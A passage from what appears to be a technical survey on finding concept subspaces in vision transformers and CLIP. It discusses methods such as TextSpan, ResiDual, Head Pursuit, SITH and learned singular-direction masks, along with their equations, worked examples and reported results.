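
These projectors may not isolate an attribute. Text vectors occupy their own region of the joint space, so they have a common part. Unless one subtracts it, the colour span and the shape span share a direction. Photographs also mix attributes. Forests are green, for example, so a component that only identifies places can correlate with the representation's colour coordinates. The score doesn't penalise this, because it measures whether a component contains an attribute, regardless of what else it contains. Finally, an average of correlations depends on which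 basis one picks for the span, even though the span doesn't change.

To test the ranking, the researchers compared it with a second score. For each value, they computed how similar a component's contribution was to the text, and how similar CLIP's own image representation was to the same text. They correlated the two across images and averaged over the values of the attribute. Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, then compares the orderings from the two scores:

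| Model | Ordering attributes for a component | Ordering components for an attribute |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| DINO | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| DINOv2 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Swin | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| MaxViT | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Agreement on how to order components also varies between attributes. It is 0.82–0.91 for location but only 0.51 for shape in DINOv2 and 0.56 for texture in DeiT. The first column matters more for finding subspaces because it concerns which attributes a given component carries. It is clearly lower than the second column in three of the five models. Both scores rely on CLIP and the same phrases, so the table mainly shows that the ranking is consistent. A misleading CLIP text vector for "slimy texture", for example, would affect both scores.

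### Models without a text encoder

DeiT, DINO and the other models in that table depend on the linear maps into CLIP's space described in the first section. Balasubramanian and colleagues trained these maps, written $f_i$ for component $i$, with a method called CompAlign. The mapped contributions should add up to CLIP's representation of the same image, and training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-\cos\left(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\text{CLIP}}\right)\right] + \lambda\sum_i \left\lVert f_i^\top f_i - I\right\rVert_F .$$

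The first term measures how far the sum points away from CLIP's representation, and needs only unlabeled images. By itself, it would let a map shrink the strongest direction in a contribution and magnify a faint one, and TextSpan would then describe the faint one. The researchers therefore require that a longer vector stay at least as long as a shorter one after mapping, both within a component and between components. They prove that only rotations and reflections, all scaled by the same constant, satisfy this, because vectors of equal length must stay equal in length, which forces the maps to stretch every direction by the same factor. The second term of the loss pushes each map towards this form without enforcing it exactly.

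Such maps are also useful for subspaces because they preserve angles. If $f_i$ is orthogonal, perpendicular subspaces of the component's output stay perpendicular in CLIP's space, and $f_i^\top$ maps a colour subspace defined by text to a subspace of the same dimension in the original model. An arbitrary linear map could change the angles between the colour and shape subspaces, making them look more or less separate than they are in the original model.

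DeiT's classifier contains a vector for each ImageNet class, so TextSpan can describe a component with these vectors directly, without going through CLIP. To check the labels, the researchers compared the ten classes TextSpan chose directly with the ten it chose after mapping to CLIP's space. On average, 18.5% matched exactly. The rate was 15.5% without the orthogonality term and 8% with a single map for all components. For one component, the direct list consisted mostly of furniture and interiors. The list after mapping shared the bathtub, dining table and shoji screen. Its other classes included a filing cabinet and a bookstore, but also the unrelated red wolf and snorkel.

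Two random lists of ten out of a thousand classes would match about 1% of the time, so the maps preserve information. But with fewer than two exact matches in ten, a single label for a component outside CLIP is unreliable. Broader themes are safer, since a filing cabinet counts as a miss here although it fits the furniture theme. The components' roles aren't an artefact of the maps, because in the handbag retrieval experiment CLIP was used only to choose the components, and the search for similar images used their original contributions.

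### Keeping one kind of variation and suppressing the rest

The methods so far find concepts that are present but don't try to exclude others. In *Parts of Speech-Grounded Subspaces in Vision-Language Models* (2023), Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues defined each subspace by what it excludes as well as what it captures. They started from the idea that word classes correspond roughly to visual properties, with nouns naming objects and adjectives describing appearance. They then looked for directions in CLIP's joint space along which words of one class vary a lot and words of the other classes vary little.

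If $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance matrix of the vectors for class $p$, which records how much they vary in every direction, one can state the idea as maximising

$$\mathrm{tr}\left(Q^\top\Big(\Sigma_p - \lambda\sum_{q\neq p}\Sigma_q\Big)Q\right)$$

over matrices $Q$ with orthonormal columns. The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily variation from other classes counts against a direction. The solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of the matrix in brackets, so no iterative training is necessary.

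Suppose that adjectives have variance 5 along one axis and 4 along another, while nouns have variance 5 and 1 along the same axes. PCA on the adjectives would choose the first axis, where nouns vary just as much. With $\lambda = 1$, the differences are 0 and 3, so the new criterion chooses the second axis, which captures slightly less variation in appearance but much less variation in objects.

This comes closer than TextSpan or the attribute score to meeting the second requirement, that other concepts be unreadable inside the subspace. However, Oldfield and colleagues apply the subspaces to the final embedding, where overlapping contributions from different heads can no longer be separated. The criterion doesn't mathematically require the final embedding, so one could estimate the same matrices from a single head's contributions, given a way to sort the variation into kinds.

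### Principal components and what they miss

Basile and colleagues looked for structure in the outputs without starting from text. They recorded the heads of five large vision transformers on 80,000 ImageNet images and estimated the dimension of each head's outputs in two ways. The linear estimate is the number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance. The nonlinear estimate, called TwoNN, uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours to work out how many numbers it would take to locate a point on a possibly curved surface. For OpenCLIP-L, a version of ViT-L/14 trained on public data, the averages per head include:

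| Layer | Linear dimension | Nonlinear dimension | Variance on first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.4 | 20.2 | 50% |
| 9 | 59.6 | 30.3 | 14% |
| 23 | 60.2 | 19.1 | 9% |

In the last layer, about 19 numbers would locate an output, but the outputs curve through about 60 dimensions. The other models show broadly the same pattern, with the widest gap in DINOv2 (14.6 against 62.6). Similarly, a single angle locates a hue on a colour wheel, but the circle of hues spans two dimensions. Curvature therefore doesn't rule out a linear subspace for a concept, although the subspace may need more dimensions than the concept has degrees of freedom.

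To test whether the first principal components are the ones that carry a head's role, the researchers described each head of OpenCLIP-L's last four attention layers twice, once with TextSpan and once by applying matching pursuit to its first principal component alone. They compared the two sets of five sentences by cosine similarity and expressed the result as a Z-score, the number of standard deviations from the similarity expected between TextSpan's choices and the list as a whole.

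The letters head, 22.8, had the highest score, 4.93. TextSpan returned the letters F, V, D, T and X, and the first principal component gave F, P, T, X and B. Head 20.8 had the lowest score, 0.02, and its sentences shared little more than a vague theme of scenery. Of the 64 heads, 14 scored above 2 and 29 below 1.

Heads with a clear role can still score low, as the two colour heads in layer 22 did, at 0.58 and 0.59. For head 22.0, agreement was 0.96 with the first component and 3.73 with the second. A head's role can therefore lie in a later component or be spread over several, so picking the component with the most variance is a poor way to find a concept.

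Principal components also depend on the images, as the toy example in the first section showed. To measure how much, Basile and colleagues computed the components on 14 datasets, from photographs and sketches to satellite images and random pixels, and compared ImageNet's components with those of the other 13. Their similarity measure repeatedly pairs the most similar remaining components, one from each dataset, weights each pair by how strong its components are, and combines the results into a number between 0 and 1. It doesn't require the two datasets to contain matching images.

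Heads in the early layers had almost the same components on every dataset. Similarity generally declined with depth, and in the last layers only a few heads stood out for each dataset. Head 23.10, which deals with numbers, stood out for both MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). Head 22.11, the one with the greys, differed strongly between ImageNet and a dataset of black-and-white sketches. The researchers conclude that the roles of specialised heads are surprisingly stable. The decline in the late layers matters at least as much to anyone reusing a subspace, because those layers have most of the direct effect in CLIP. A colour subspace found on photographs may not describe what the same head writes for drawings.

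### Reweighting components for a task

The same researchers then used principal components to improve classification. They began with whole heads, keeping only the best 5% and setting every other component to zero. They ranked the heads in several ways, including by the attribute score above, with class names in place of colours or shapes. With this ranking, OpenCLIP-L's average accuracy over ten datasets rose from 0.70 for the full model to 0.73, while keeping random heads instead gave 0.33. On MNIST, accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.84. Much of the other components' output evidently interferes with recognising digits. Keeping every head and learning a weight for each raised the ten-dataset average to 0.84.

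Their method ResiDual goes inside the components. Let the rows of $\Phi$ be the principal components of one unit, computed on ImageNet, and $\bar c$ its mean contribution. ResiDual replaces the contribution $c$ with

$$c' = \Phi^\top\,\mathrm{diag}(\lambda)\,\Phi\,(c-\bar c).$$

The formula expresses the contribution in terms of its principal components, multiplies each coordinate by its own weight, and converts the result back. Training on labelled images adjusts only the weights $\lambda$, while the model and the text vectors for the class names stay fixed. If all the weights were 0 or 1, it would be a projector.

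The table compares ResiDual with a linear map trained on the final representation. Accuracies are averages over the ten datasets, and the number of trained parameters is for OpenCLIP-L.

| What training adjusts | BLIP-L | CLIP-L | OpenCLIP-L | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map on the final representation | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 590,000 |
| ResiDual on all heads and MLP blocks | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 43,000 |
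| ResiDual on heads, components up to 90% of variance | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 13,200 |
| Principal components of the final representation | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 768 |

In OpenCLIP-L, weighting whole heads gave 0.84 and weighting directions inside heads gave 0.91, which suggests that many heads write some directions that help with a task and others that don't. Weighting the final representation's components also gave only 0.84, which fits the earlier argument for separating directions before adding up the contributions. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the better versions also have many more parameters, and on most datasets the linear map recovers nearly as much from the final representation. On SVHN, however, the linear map reaches 0.75 and ResiDual 0.86, perhaps because the sum obscures information about digits that individual components still have.

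None of this isolates a concept, because the weights reflect how much each component helps with a task. Shape, colour and background can all help in telling cars from birds, for example, and a component that helps gets a large weight whether it carries one of these attributes or several. A low weight means only that the component doesn't help with the task, not that it is meaningless.

There is also a geometric limit. ResiDual can strengthen or weaken principal components but can't rotate them. Suppose colour lies along the diagonal between two components, in the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The projector onto this direction is

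$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix},$$

which isn't diagonal, so no choice of weights can produce it. Keeping both components preserves colour along with whatever lies on the other diagonal, and removing either one damages both. Training the weights to predict a single attribute, with a penalty for predicting others, would bring the method closer to the goal, but it would still depend on concepts lining up with the axes of greatest variance. Singular vectors of the weights, the subject of the next section, come from the model alone and don't change with the dataset.

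### Head Pursuit in models that write text

Many newer vision systems describe images in words by feeding a vision encoder's output into a language model. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) adapted matching pursuit to the language model's attention heads. These systems have no joint image-text space to supply sentence vectors, so the method takes its dictionary from the unembedding matrix, which the model uses to choose its next word. Each row is a vector for one token, meaning a word or piece of a word.

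To find the heads for colour, the researchers run SOMP on each head's outputs with the dictionary restricted to colour words, typically for 50 rounds. They then compute the fraction of the head's variance that the chosen words explain, and count the heads with the highest fractions as colour heads. Unlike the attribute score of 2024, this fraction falls if a head also encodes a lot of other information. Here too the method produces a candidate subspace for every head, the span of the chosen colour words, but uses it only to rank heads.

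The researchers intervene on whole heads, multiplying a head's output by −1 to suppress a concept and by 5 to strengthen it. They tested this by having LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that answers questions about images, write captions for photographs from the Flickr30k collection. Inverting 16 colour heads removed almost all colour words, while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80% of its original value. A caption about a small dachshund in a pink sweater lost only the word "pink". Strengthening 32 heads increased the number of colour words by more than 60%. The same method also worked for words about sentiment and quantity.

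On all six image classification datasets, inverting the 32 heads that best matched the dataset's class names greatly reduced accuracy, while inverting 32 random heads from the same layers reduced it much less. Related tasks, such as MNIST and SVHN, shared many heads, and inverting the heads chosen for either one also made the model worse at recognizing traffic signs, many of which contain numbers. Inverting only 16 heads barely changed accuracy on a dataset of textures, so information about texture may be more redundant.

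These results meet part of the fourth requirement, that changing a component should alter behaviour as the concept predicts, with outputs that a person can read. But they concern the stage where the model describes an image in words. A model that no longer writes "pink" may still represent the sweater's colour in its vision encoder, or even in other heads of the language model. The results also don't show that the heads carry only colour. Multiplying a head's output by −1 inverts everything in it, and a caption with only one or two details can easily hide the loss of other information. Basile and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling whole heads is a simple intervention and that an incomplete word list can bias the choice of heads.

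Since the method already computes a span of colour words for each head, one could rescale only the part of the output inside it:

$$c' = c + (\alpha-1)\,QQ^\top c,$$

where the columns of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis for the span and $\alpha$ is the factor, such as −1 or 5. If the captions then lost their colours and the rest of their content survived better than under inversion of the whole head, that would be evidence for a colour subspace inside the head. If removing the span made no difference, the head's effect on colour words would have to come from somewhere else in its output, or from what later layers do with it.

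## Finding subspaces from the weights of heads and MLP blocks

The singular vectors of a head's value-output matrix are candidate directions that can be found without running the model on any images. SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), a method by Gentile and colleagues, factors each head's matrix, describes each writing direction in words, and edits the model by changing the singular values, which set the directions' strengths.

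### Factoring a head and translating its directions

For a head in ViT-L/14, the factorisation is

$$W_{VO} = \sum_{k=1}^{64} s_k\, u_k v_k^\top .$$

The head reads its input's component along $v_k$, multiplies it by the strength $s_k$ and writes the result along $u_k$. Because a head receives normalised tokens, Gentile and colleagues first build the normalisation into the matrix. They multiply the weights by the learned scaling $\gamma$ and remove the direction in which all entries are equal, since subtracting a token's mean already deletes it. They leave out the division by $\sigma$, which changes a token's length but not its direction.

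To compare a writing direction with words, Gentile and colleagues pass it through CLIP's final normalisation and projection, scale it to length 1 and subtract the average image vector. They also subtract the average text vector from every concept's text vector, which reduces the gap between images and text. The average image vector comes from CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned images. SITH finds the directions without data but needs this one average to label them, so Gentile and colleagues' description of it as data-free applies only to the directions.

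The words come from ConceptNet, a database of 1.35 million words and phrases. TextSpan's list of sentences is far shorter. The researchers compared four lists, and ConceptNet gave the most accurate reconstructions with every labelling method they tried. One of the smaller lists drops near-synonyms, so labels drawn from it can't distinguish cherry red from scarlet red. Two of them also leave out violent and sexual terms, which are needed to find and remove the corresponding directions.

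### COMP: labels that fit together

The simplest label for a direction is a list of the concepts closest to it. This works badly when the direction combines several things. If a direction stands for a red apple and the list has only "red" and "apple", the closest concept gives half the meaning. SITH instead approximates the direction $\hat u$ by a sum of a few concept vectors $g_j$ with coefficients that can't be negative:

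$$\hat u \approx \sum_{j\in S} a_j g_j, \qquad a_j \ge 0, \quad |S| = K .$$

The algorithm that chooses the set $S$ is Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP). It starts with a residual $r = \hat u$ and an empty set, then repeats three steps until it has $K$ concepts:

1. Give each remaining concept the score $r\cdot g_j + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} g_i\cdot g_j$. In the first round there is no second term.
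2. Add the concept with the highest score to $S$.
3. Refit all the coefficients by least squares, without allowing negative values, and set $r$ to the part of $\hat u$ that the new sum still misses.

The first term favours concepts that capture what the current set misses, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, favours concepts similar to those already in the set. At $\lambda = 0$, COMP becomes ordinary non-negative matching pursuit.

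Suppose the algorithm has already chosen "scarlet". "Telephone" has an inner product of 0.30 with the residual and a similarity of 0.1 to "scarlet", while "crimson" has an inner product of 0.22 and a similarity of 0.7. Ordinary matching pursuit picks "telephone" next. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the value used for the labels below, "telephone" scores 0.33 and "crimson" scores 0.43, so COMP picks "crimson".

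| Head | Rank by strength | Concepts, with coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 23.8 | 1 | pink red (0.31), red telephone (0.16), red and white factors (0.15), scarlet reds (0.15), red background (0.14) |
| 22.7 | 1 | late december (0.19), winterwear (0.18), barren trees in winter (0.17), winter buds (0.16), winter in valley (0.14) |
| 21.11 | 4 | ocean beach (0.13), surf culture (0.12), sandiego (0.11), catalina island (0.11), southern california (0.02) |
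| 20.4 | 1 | two girls (0.21), doublepack (0.21), two combatants (0.19), comedy duos (0.17), two credit cards (0.16) |

SITH links head 22.7 to seasons and head 21.11 to geographical locations, as TextSpan had already done. Both methods use CLIP's text encoder, but TextSpan starts from the heads' outputs and SITH from their weights, so their agreement is some evidence that the roles are real. SITH also gives narrower labels, such as winter for a single direction in the season head. Other CLIP-style models, both smaller and larger, have similar heads for colours, locations, people and letters.

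### A coherent label can hide a mixed direction

Gentile and colleagues measured the labels' fidelity and coherence. Fidelity is the cosine similarity between a direction and its reconstruction from the chosen concepts. Coherence is a rating from 1 to 5, given by the language model GPT-5-mini, of how well the concepts fit together. Listing the closest concepts gave coherent labels but poor reconstructions, and longer lists hardly improved the reconstructions. Ordinary matching pursuit gave accurate reconstructions, but from concepts that were often barely related. COMP fell between the two methods, keeping most of matching pursuit's fidelity with much better coherence.

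None of the methods reproduced every direction, even with 50 concepts. The researchers suggest that some directions hold information that has no verbal description. When they replaced the last layer's writing directions with reconstructions, classification accuracy barely changed on several datasets. However, fidelity is highest in the last layer and falls in earlier ones. Earlier layers may encode simpler visual features that ConceptNet has no words for, and CLIP's final projection suits their directions less well. Reading directions also have slightly lower fidelity than writing directions.

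The coherence ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because COMP is designed to choose similar concepts. If a direction carried both redness and the letter V, COMP with a strong preference for coherence could list five concepts related to red, and only the lower fidelity would hint that the list was incomplete. Since leakage is the main worry for concept subspaces, ordinary matching pursuit may be more useful here, because its less coherent lists can reveal unrelated concepts.

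In a separate test of the labels, the researchers found the images whose class token at that layer pointed most nearly in each direction, and a vision-language model judged whether those images matched the direction's label. Agreement was high in all four layers, especially the last. But the class token already contains what many earlier components wrote, so the test is better evidence that the label fits the direction than that this head writes the direction for those images.

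The labels also describe only one end of each direction. SVD returns an arbitrary sign, because reversing the signs of both $u_k$ and $v_k$ leaves the matrix unchanged. COMP allows no negative coefficients, so it would describe $-u_k$ with different concepts. An image can fall on either side, so one should label both ends before deciding what a direction represents.

### Assembling a colour subspace

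Head 23.8 has the clearest colour theme. Its five strongest channels are all about colours:

| Channel | Reading direction | Writing direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellowish | red |
| 2 | orange | purple |
| 3 | yellow | blue |
| 4 | light green | orange |
| 5 | brown | yellow and blue |

One shouldn't take the pairs too literally, since it would be odd for a colour detector to add blue whenever it read yellow. The single-ended labels and the lower fidelity of the reading directions may both contribute to such pairings. Only the writing directions matter for a subspace of the head's output.

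Collect the five writing directions as the columns of $Q = (u_1,\dots,u_5)$. They are already orthonormal, so $QQ^\top c$ is a candidate for the colour part of the head's contribution. One can also edit the weights. Setting the five strengths to zero gives

$$W'_{VO} = (I - QQ^\top)\,W_{VO}.$$

The weight edit has a broader effect than mean-ablating the contribution. It changes what the head writes to every token, which changes the inputs to later layers. It also removes the average colour signal along with the differences between images.

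The five directions may not be enough. None of the five writing labels is about green or black, so one would have to search the other 59 channels, and then other heads, for the missing colours. The last four layers alone have 64 heads with 64 channels each, or 4,096 directions, which is too many to inspect by hand. SITH therefore has GPT-5-mini rate, from 1 to 5, how closely each direction's five concepts and their coefficients relate to the target concept, and applies a threshold to the ratings to choose which directions to edit.

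The choice of threshold matters because a single direction can mix several concepts. When the researchers removed background information for Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures discussed in "Testing whether a subspace isolates a concept", they deleted every direction with a score of 3 or more. The prompt's example of a score of 3 is a direction with the concepts "mountain peak", "hiker" and "hiking boots". Such a direction would be deleted as background, although two of its three concepts are a person and footwear. Raising the threshold would keep the hiker but also the mountain, because deleting whole directions can't separate concepts that share one.

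### Editing concepts by changing strengths

The general edit multiplies each strength by its own factor $f_k$:

$$W'_{VO} = \sum_k f_k s_k\, u_k v_k^\top .$$

Gentile and colleagues used this to adapt CLIP to three classification tasks without training. They applied COMP to the class names, with the names themselves excluded from the vocabulary, to get a list of relevant concepts. The relevance $R_k$ of a direction is a weighted sum over the concepts in its label, in which each counts according to its similarity to the closest concept on that list. The factor is

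$$f_k = \max(0.8,\; R_k + \tau),$$

so the edit strengthens relevant directions and weakens the others by at most 20%. The constant $\tau$ determines where the boundary lies. Here a formula chooses the factors, not a language model.

| Accuracy (%) | Original | Random factors | SITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers 102 | 76.5 | 76.4 | 77.5 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | 36.6 | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| DTD (textures) | 50.1 | 49.9 | 50.9 |

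The gains are small but consistent, while random factors slightly lowered accuracy on all three datasets. This suggests the labels contain information about what the directions do. It doesn't show that any direction carries a single concept, because a direction that mixes several concepts also helps if one of them is relevant.

The same approach worked less well for unsafe content. GPT-5-mini rated each direction for violence, sexual content, hate and similar categories. The researchers set the strength to 0 for scores of 4 or 5, and to −1, which reverses what the channel writes, for a score of 3. They then tested retrieval on ViSU, a dataset of paired safe and unsafe images and captions. The correct result is always the safe counterpart, even if the query is unsafe. The table shows how often it appeared in the first ten results, both for this method and for Safe-CLIP, a model trained for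 this purpose.

| Query | OpenCLIP | With SITH | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe text | 75.1 | 74.5 | 69.2 |
| Safe image | 77.0 | 77.3 | 73.9 |
| Unsafe text | 29.3 | 29.5 | 46.3 |
| Unsafe image | 38.9 | 40.4 | 62.3 |

On unsafe queries, SITH improved the results by 0.2 and 1.5 points, while Safe-CLIP scored more than 16 points higher than unedited OpenCLIP. Gentile and colleagues point out that their edited model beats Safe-CLIP on safe queries, but the unedited model does too. The comparison is only rough because Safe-CLIP and the edited model start from different versions of CLIP.

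The edit may have failed because it changed only the last four attention layers of the image encoder and left the text encoder unchanged. It may also have failed because unsafe content is spread over many directions whose labels look harmless. The retrieval scores don't distinguish between these explanations, which have different consequences for concept subspaces.

### Learning which directions a task needs

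One can also choose directions by their effect on the model's behaviour rather than by their labels. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) did this in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 layers. It factored the weights of all the attention heads and MLP blocks, including the biases, and learned a number $m_k$ between 0 and 1 for each singular direction. A direction with $m_k = 1$ works normally, while one with $m_k = 0$ receives its input from a corrupted sentence, a slightly altered version of the original that has a different correct answer.

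In a head's value-output matrix, with $x$ for the input from the original sentence and $x'$ for the input from the corrupted one, the output becomes

$$\sum_k s_k\, u_k v_k^\top\big(m_k x + (1-m_k)x'\big).$$

This resembles the artificial combination of two images' contributions described earlier, but it uses fractional weights instead of strictly separating the part inside the subspace from the remainder. For the matrix that computes attention scores, the method only shrinks the masked directions, because mixing in the second sentence would interfere with the scores.

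Training leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the masks, to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\Vert\, p_m\big) + \lambda\sum_k m_k .$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_m$ are from the original predictions $p$. The second term penalises every direction that stays on. Minimising both terms together favours a small set of directions that is sufficient for a task.

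The experiments used three standard tasks. In the first, the model has to complete sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to". In the second, it has to produce a number greater than an earlier one, and in the third, it has to choose a pronoun that fits a name.

| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked / full | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
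| Indirect object | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not reported | 0.33 |
| Gender pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |

The model can still do the pronoun task with nearly all directions removed, and it loses about nine points of accuracy on the first task. An exact match of 0.33 on the number task is poor, even though Ahmad and colleagues describe all three results as faithful. The learned sets of directions reproduced the model's predictions much better than the strongest directions or random ones. The size of a direction's singular value is therefore a poor indicator of whether it matters for a task, just as the size of a principal component was a poor indicator of a head's role.

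The researchers then examined head 9.6, which earlier work had identified as a "name mover", a head that attends to a name and copies it. They found three directions with separate functions. The strongest responds to the first token of a text, with values 20–25 times larger than for other tokens. The seventh separates names from actions, averaging +3.52 for names and −4.44 for words such as "went" and "gave". The 28th responds to names, often more strongly to the first mention than to later ones, for example 5.22 for the first "Kevin" and 2.07 for the second.

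These are encouraging signs that one head can hold several separable functions. But the three directions belong to the matrix that computes attention scores, so they help determine where the head attends and aren't subspaces of its output.

Ahmad and colleagues offer closer evidence from the pronoun task, where they found writing directions that favour "he" or "she". They replaced the amount written along these directions with its average for the opposite gender and also multiplied the strengths. At high multiples, nearly all the model's predictions switched. This shows that the directions can control the pronoun, but some tests used a factor of 20, which is well beyond anything the model does by itself.

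All of this evidence comes from a small language model. The method could also be used on a vision transformer, where the KL divergence could compare class predictions and the corrupted input could be the same object in another colour. The masks would then show which directions a colour task needs, but those directions might also encode shape, because the objective penalises the number of directions and not what else they encode.

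### Why singular vectors need not line up with concepts

SITH and the masks both keep or change whole singular directions, which works cleanly only if each concept has its own set of directions. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for this assumption and that using fixed directions limits what their masks can express. There are three reasons to doubt the assumption.

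**Perpendicular directions.** SVD always returns perpendicular directions, whether or not the concepts are perpendicular. Suppose a head writes "red" along (1, 0) and "tomato" along (0.8, 0.6), which overlap because tomatoes are usually red. It reads them along two perpendicular directions and multiplies both by 5, so

$$W = 5\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are about 6.7 and 2.2, and the writing directions are (0.95, 0.32) and (0.32, −0.95). The first direction lies exactly halfway between red and tomato, and the second points along the difference between them. Deleting the first leaves only this difference, and deleting the second makes the two concepts indistinguishable, so neither edit removes one concept and keeps the other.

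**Nearly equal strengths.** If two strengths are equal, any pair of perpendicular directions in the same plane is an equally valid result. If they are almost equal, tiny changes in the weights can turn the directions a long way:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 5.001 & 0 \\ 0 & 5\end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \begin{pmatrix} 5.001 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular directions of the matrix on the left lie along the axes. The change of 0.01 rotates them by nearly 44 degrees, although the head behaves almost exactly as before. If the axes represented colour and shape, each new direction would mix the two. The new directions still span the same plane, so directions with similar strengths should be treated as a group, and labels for individual directions within it mean little.

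When Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to recognise flowers, pets or birds, the writing directions hardly changed, and most of the directions that training added had labels from the relevant domain. This suggests a subspace found in the original weights might survive fine-tuning. However, their similarity measure weights each pair of directions by its strengths, so weak directions could have changed substantially without affecting the result.

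**The inputs that occur.** The weights contain no information about which inputs the head actually receives. Let $x$ be the attention-weighted average of its input tokens, with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ over a set of images. The amounts that the head writes along $u_k$ and $u_j$ have covariance

$$s_k s_j\, v_k^\top \Sigma\, v_j ,$$

which can be large even though all the singular vectors are perpendicular. If one channel responds to yellow and another to curved shapes, a photograph of a banana activates both. A classifier could then read yellow from the curved channel, which is leakage by the earlier definition. A strong channel can also be unimportant in practice because its reading direction never varies in real images.

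Factoring $W\Sigma^{1/2}$ instead of $W$ would correct for the inputs, but the writing directions would then be the principal components of the head's outputs, so the result would again depend on the dataset. Learned parameter decompositions avoid perpendicular directions (see "Finding subspaces without labels").

The weights still help find concept subspaces, because a head's colour subspace must lie within the span of its 64 writing directions, though it may not be the span of any subset of them.

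### What the nonlinearity changes in an MLP block

An MLP block applies a nonlinear function between its two matrices, so they don't collapse into one as a head's do:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}} z + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}} .$$

The function $\phi$ in CLIP is GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative numbers almost to zero. It acts separately on the 4,096 intermediate numbers, each of which is the activation of one neuron.

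Multiplying the two matrices while ignoring $\phi$ can be misleading. Suppose one neuron reads $x$, another reads $-x$, and both write along the same direction $w$. They cancel in the product of the matrices, so the block would seem to do nothing. But when $x$ is far from zero, GELU suppresses the negative input and keeps the positive one, so the block writes about $|x|\,w$, which gives later layers the magnitude of $x$.

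The nonlinearity also makes individual neurons meaningful units. In a head, one can rotate the 64 intermediate numbers and undo the rotation in the output matrix without changing the result, so the individual numbers have no special status. The same rotation in an MLP block would change what GELU does to them. If $p_n(z)$ is the activation of neuron $n$ and $w_n$ is column $n$ of $W_{\text{out}}$, the block's output is

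$$\mathrm{MLP}(z) = b_{\text{out}} + \sum_{n=1}^{4096} p_n(z)\, w_n .$$

For each neuron, the image determines only the number $p_n$, so the neuron always writes along its own fixed direction. The 4,096 directions can't all be perpendicular to each other, because the space has only 1,024 dimensions.

One can still factor $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ separately, as Ahmad and colleagues did. The writing directions of $W_{\text{out}}$ are perpendicular, but each of its reading directions is now a pattern of activity over all the neurons. Many of these patterns never occur, because GELU never outputs a value below about −0.17. Knowing which inputs occur is therefore even more important for MLP blocks than for heads.

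### MLP blocks matter mostly through later heads

Averaging the direct contributions of all MLP blocks lowers ViT-L/14's ImageNet accuracy by little more than one point. Gandelsman and colleagues found similarly small drops in ViT-B/16, from 70.22% to 67.04%, and in ViT-H/14, from 77.95% to 76.30%. A search for concept subspaces in these contributions would therefore examine a part of the model's output that affects classification accuracy by only 1–3 points. The experiment measured only classification, so averaging could remove more information about colour or lighting than about object names.

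These figures cover only direct effects and leave out everything that the MLP blocks pass to later layers. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, measured one such route, in which a neuron writes to the tokens, later attention heads read what it wrote, and those heads write to the class token. For neuron $n$ in layer $l$, this second-order effect in the joint image-text space is

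$$\varphi_n^l = \sum_{l'>l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} \left(p_i^{l,n}\,\alpha_i^{l',h}\right)\left(P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}\right).$$

The first bracket depends on the image. It multiplies the neuron's activation on token $i$ by the later head's attention to that token. The second bracket depends only on the weights. It passes the neuron's writing direction $w^{l,n}$ through the head's value-output matrix and projects the result into the joint space. Because of how this matrix factorises, the head transmits only the parts of $w^{l,n}$ that lie along its reading directions.

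The researchers worked mainly with ViT-B/32, which has 12 layers. They ablated the second-order effects of all the neurons in one layer at a time. The layers that mattered most were 8–10, which are just before or among the attention layers with the largest direct effects. In ViT-L/14, the largest drop was smaller, and the effects were spread over more layers.

Each neuron's effect was significant in less than 2% of images. In all other images, replacing the effect with its average barely changed accuracy, but replacing it in the 100 images where it was largest clearly lowered accuracy. A neuron that matters in so few images plausibly represents a narrow concept.

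A neuron's second-order effect could point in many directions, because every later head transforms $w^{l,n}$ differently. Gandelsman and colleagues approximated it with a single direction $r_n$ (the first principal component of the neuron's largest effects) plus a constant. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed when they did this for all the neurons in a layer at once, but in layer 9 the first component explains only 48.2% of the variance. One direction per neuron is enough to classify the object in a photograph, but the remaining variance could still contain other attributes.

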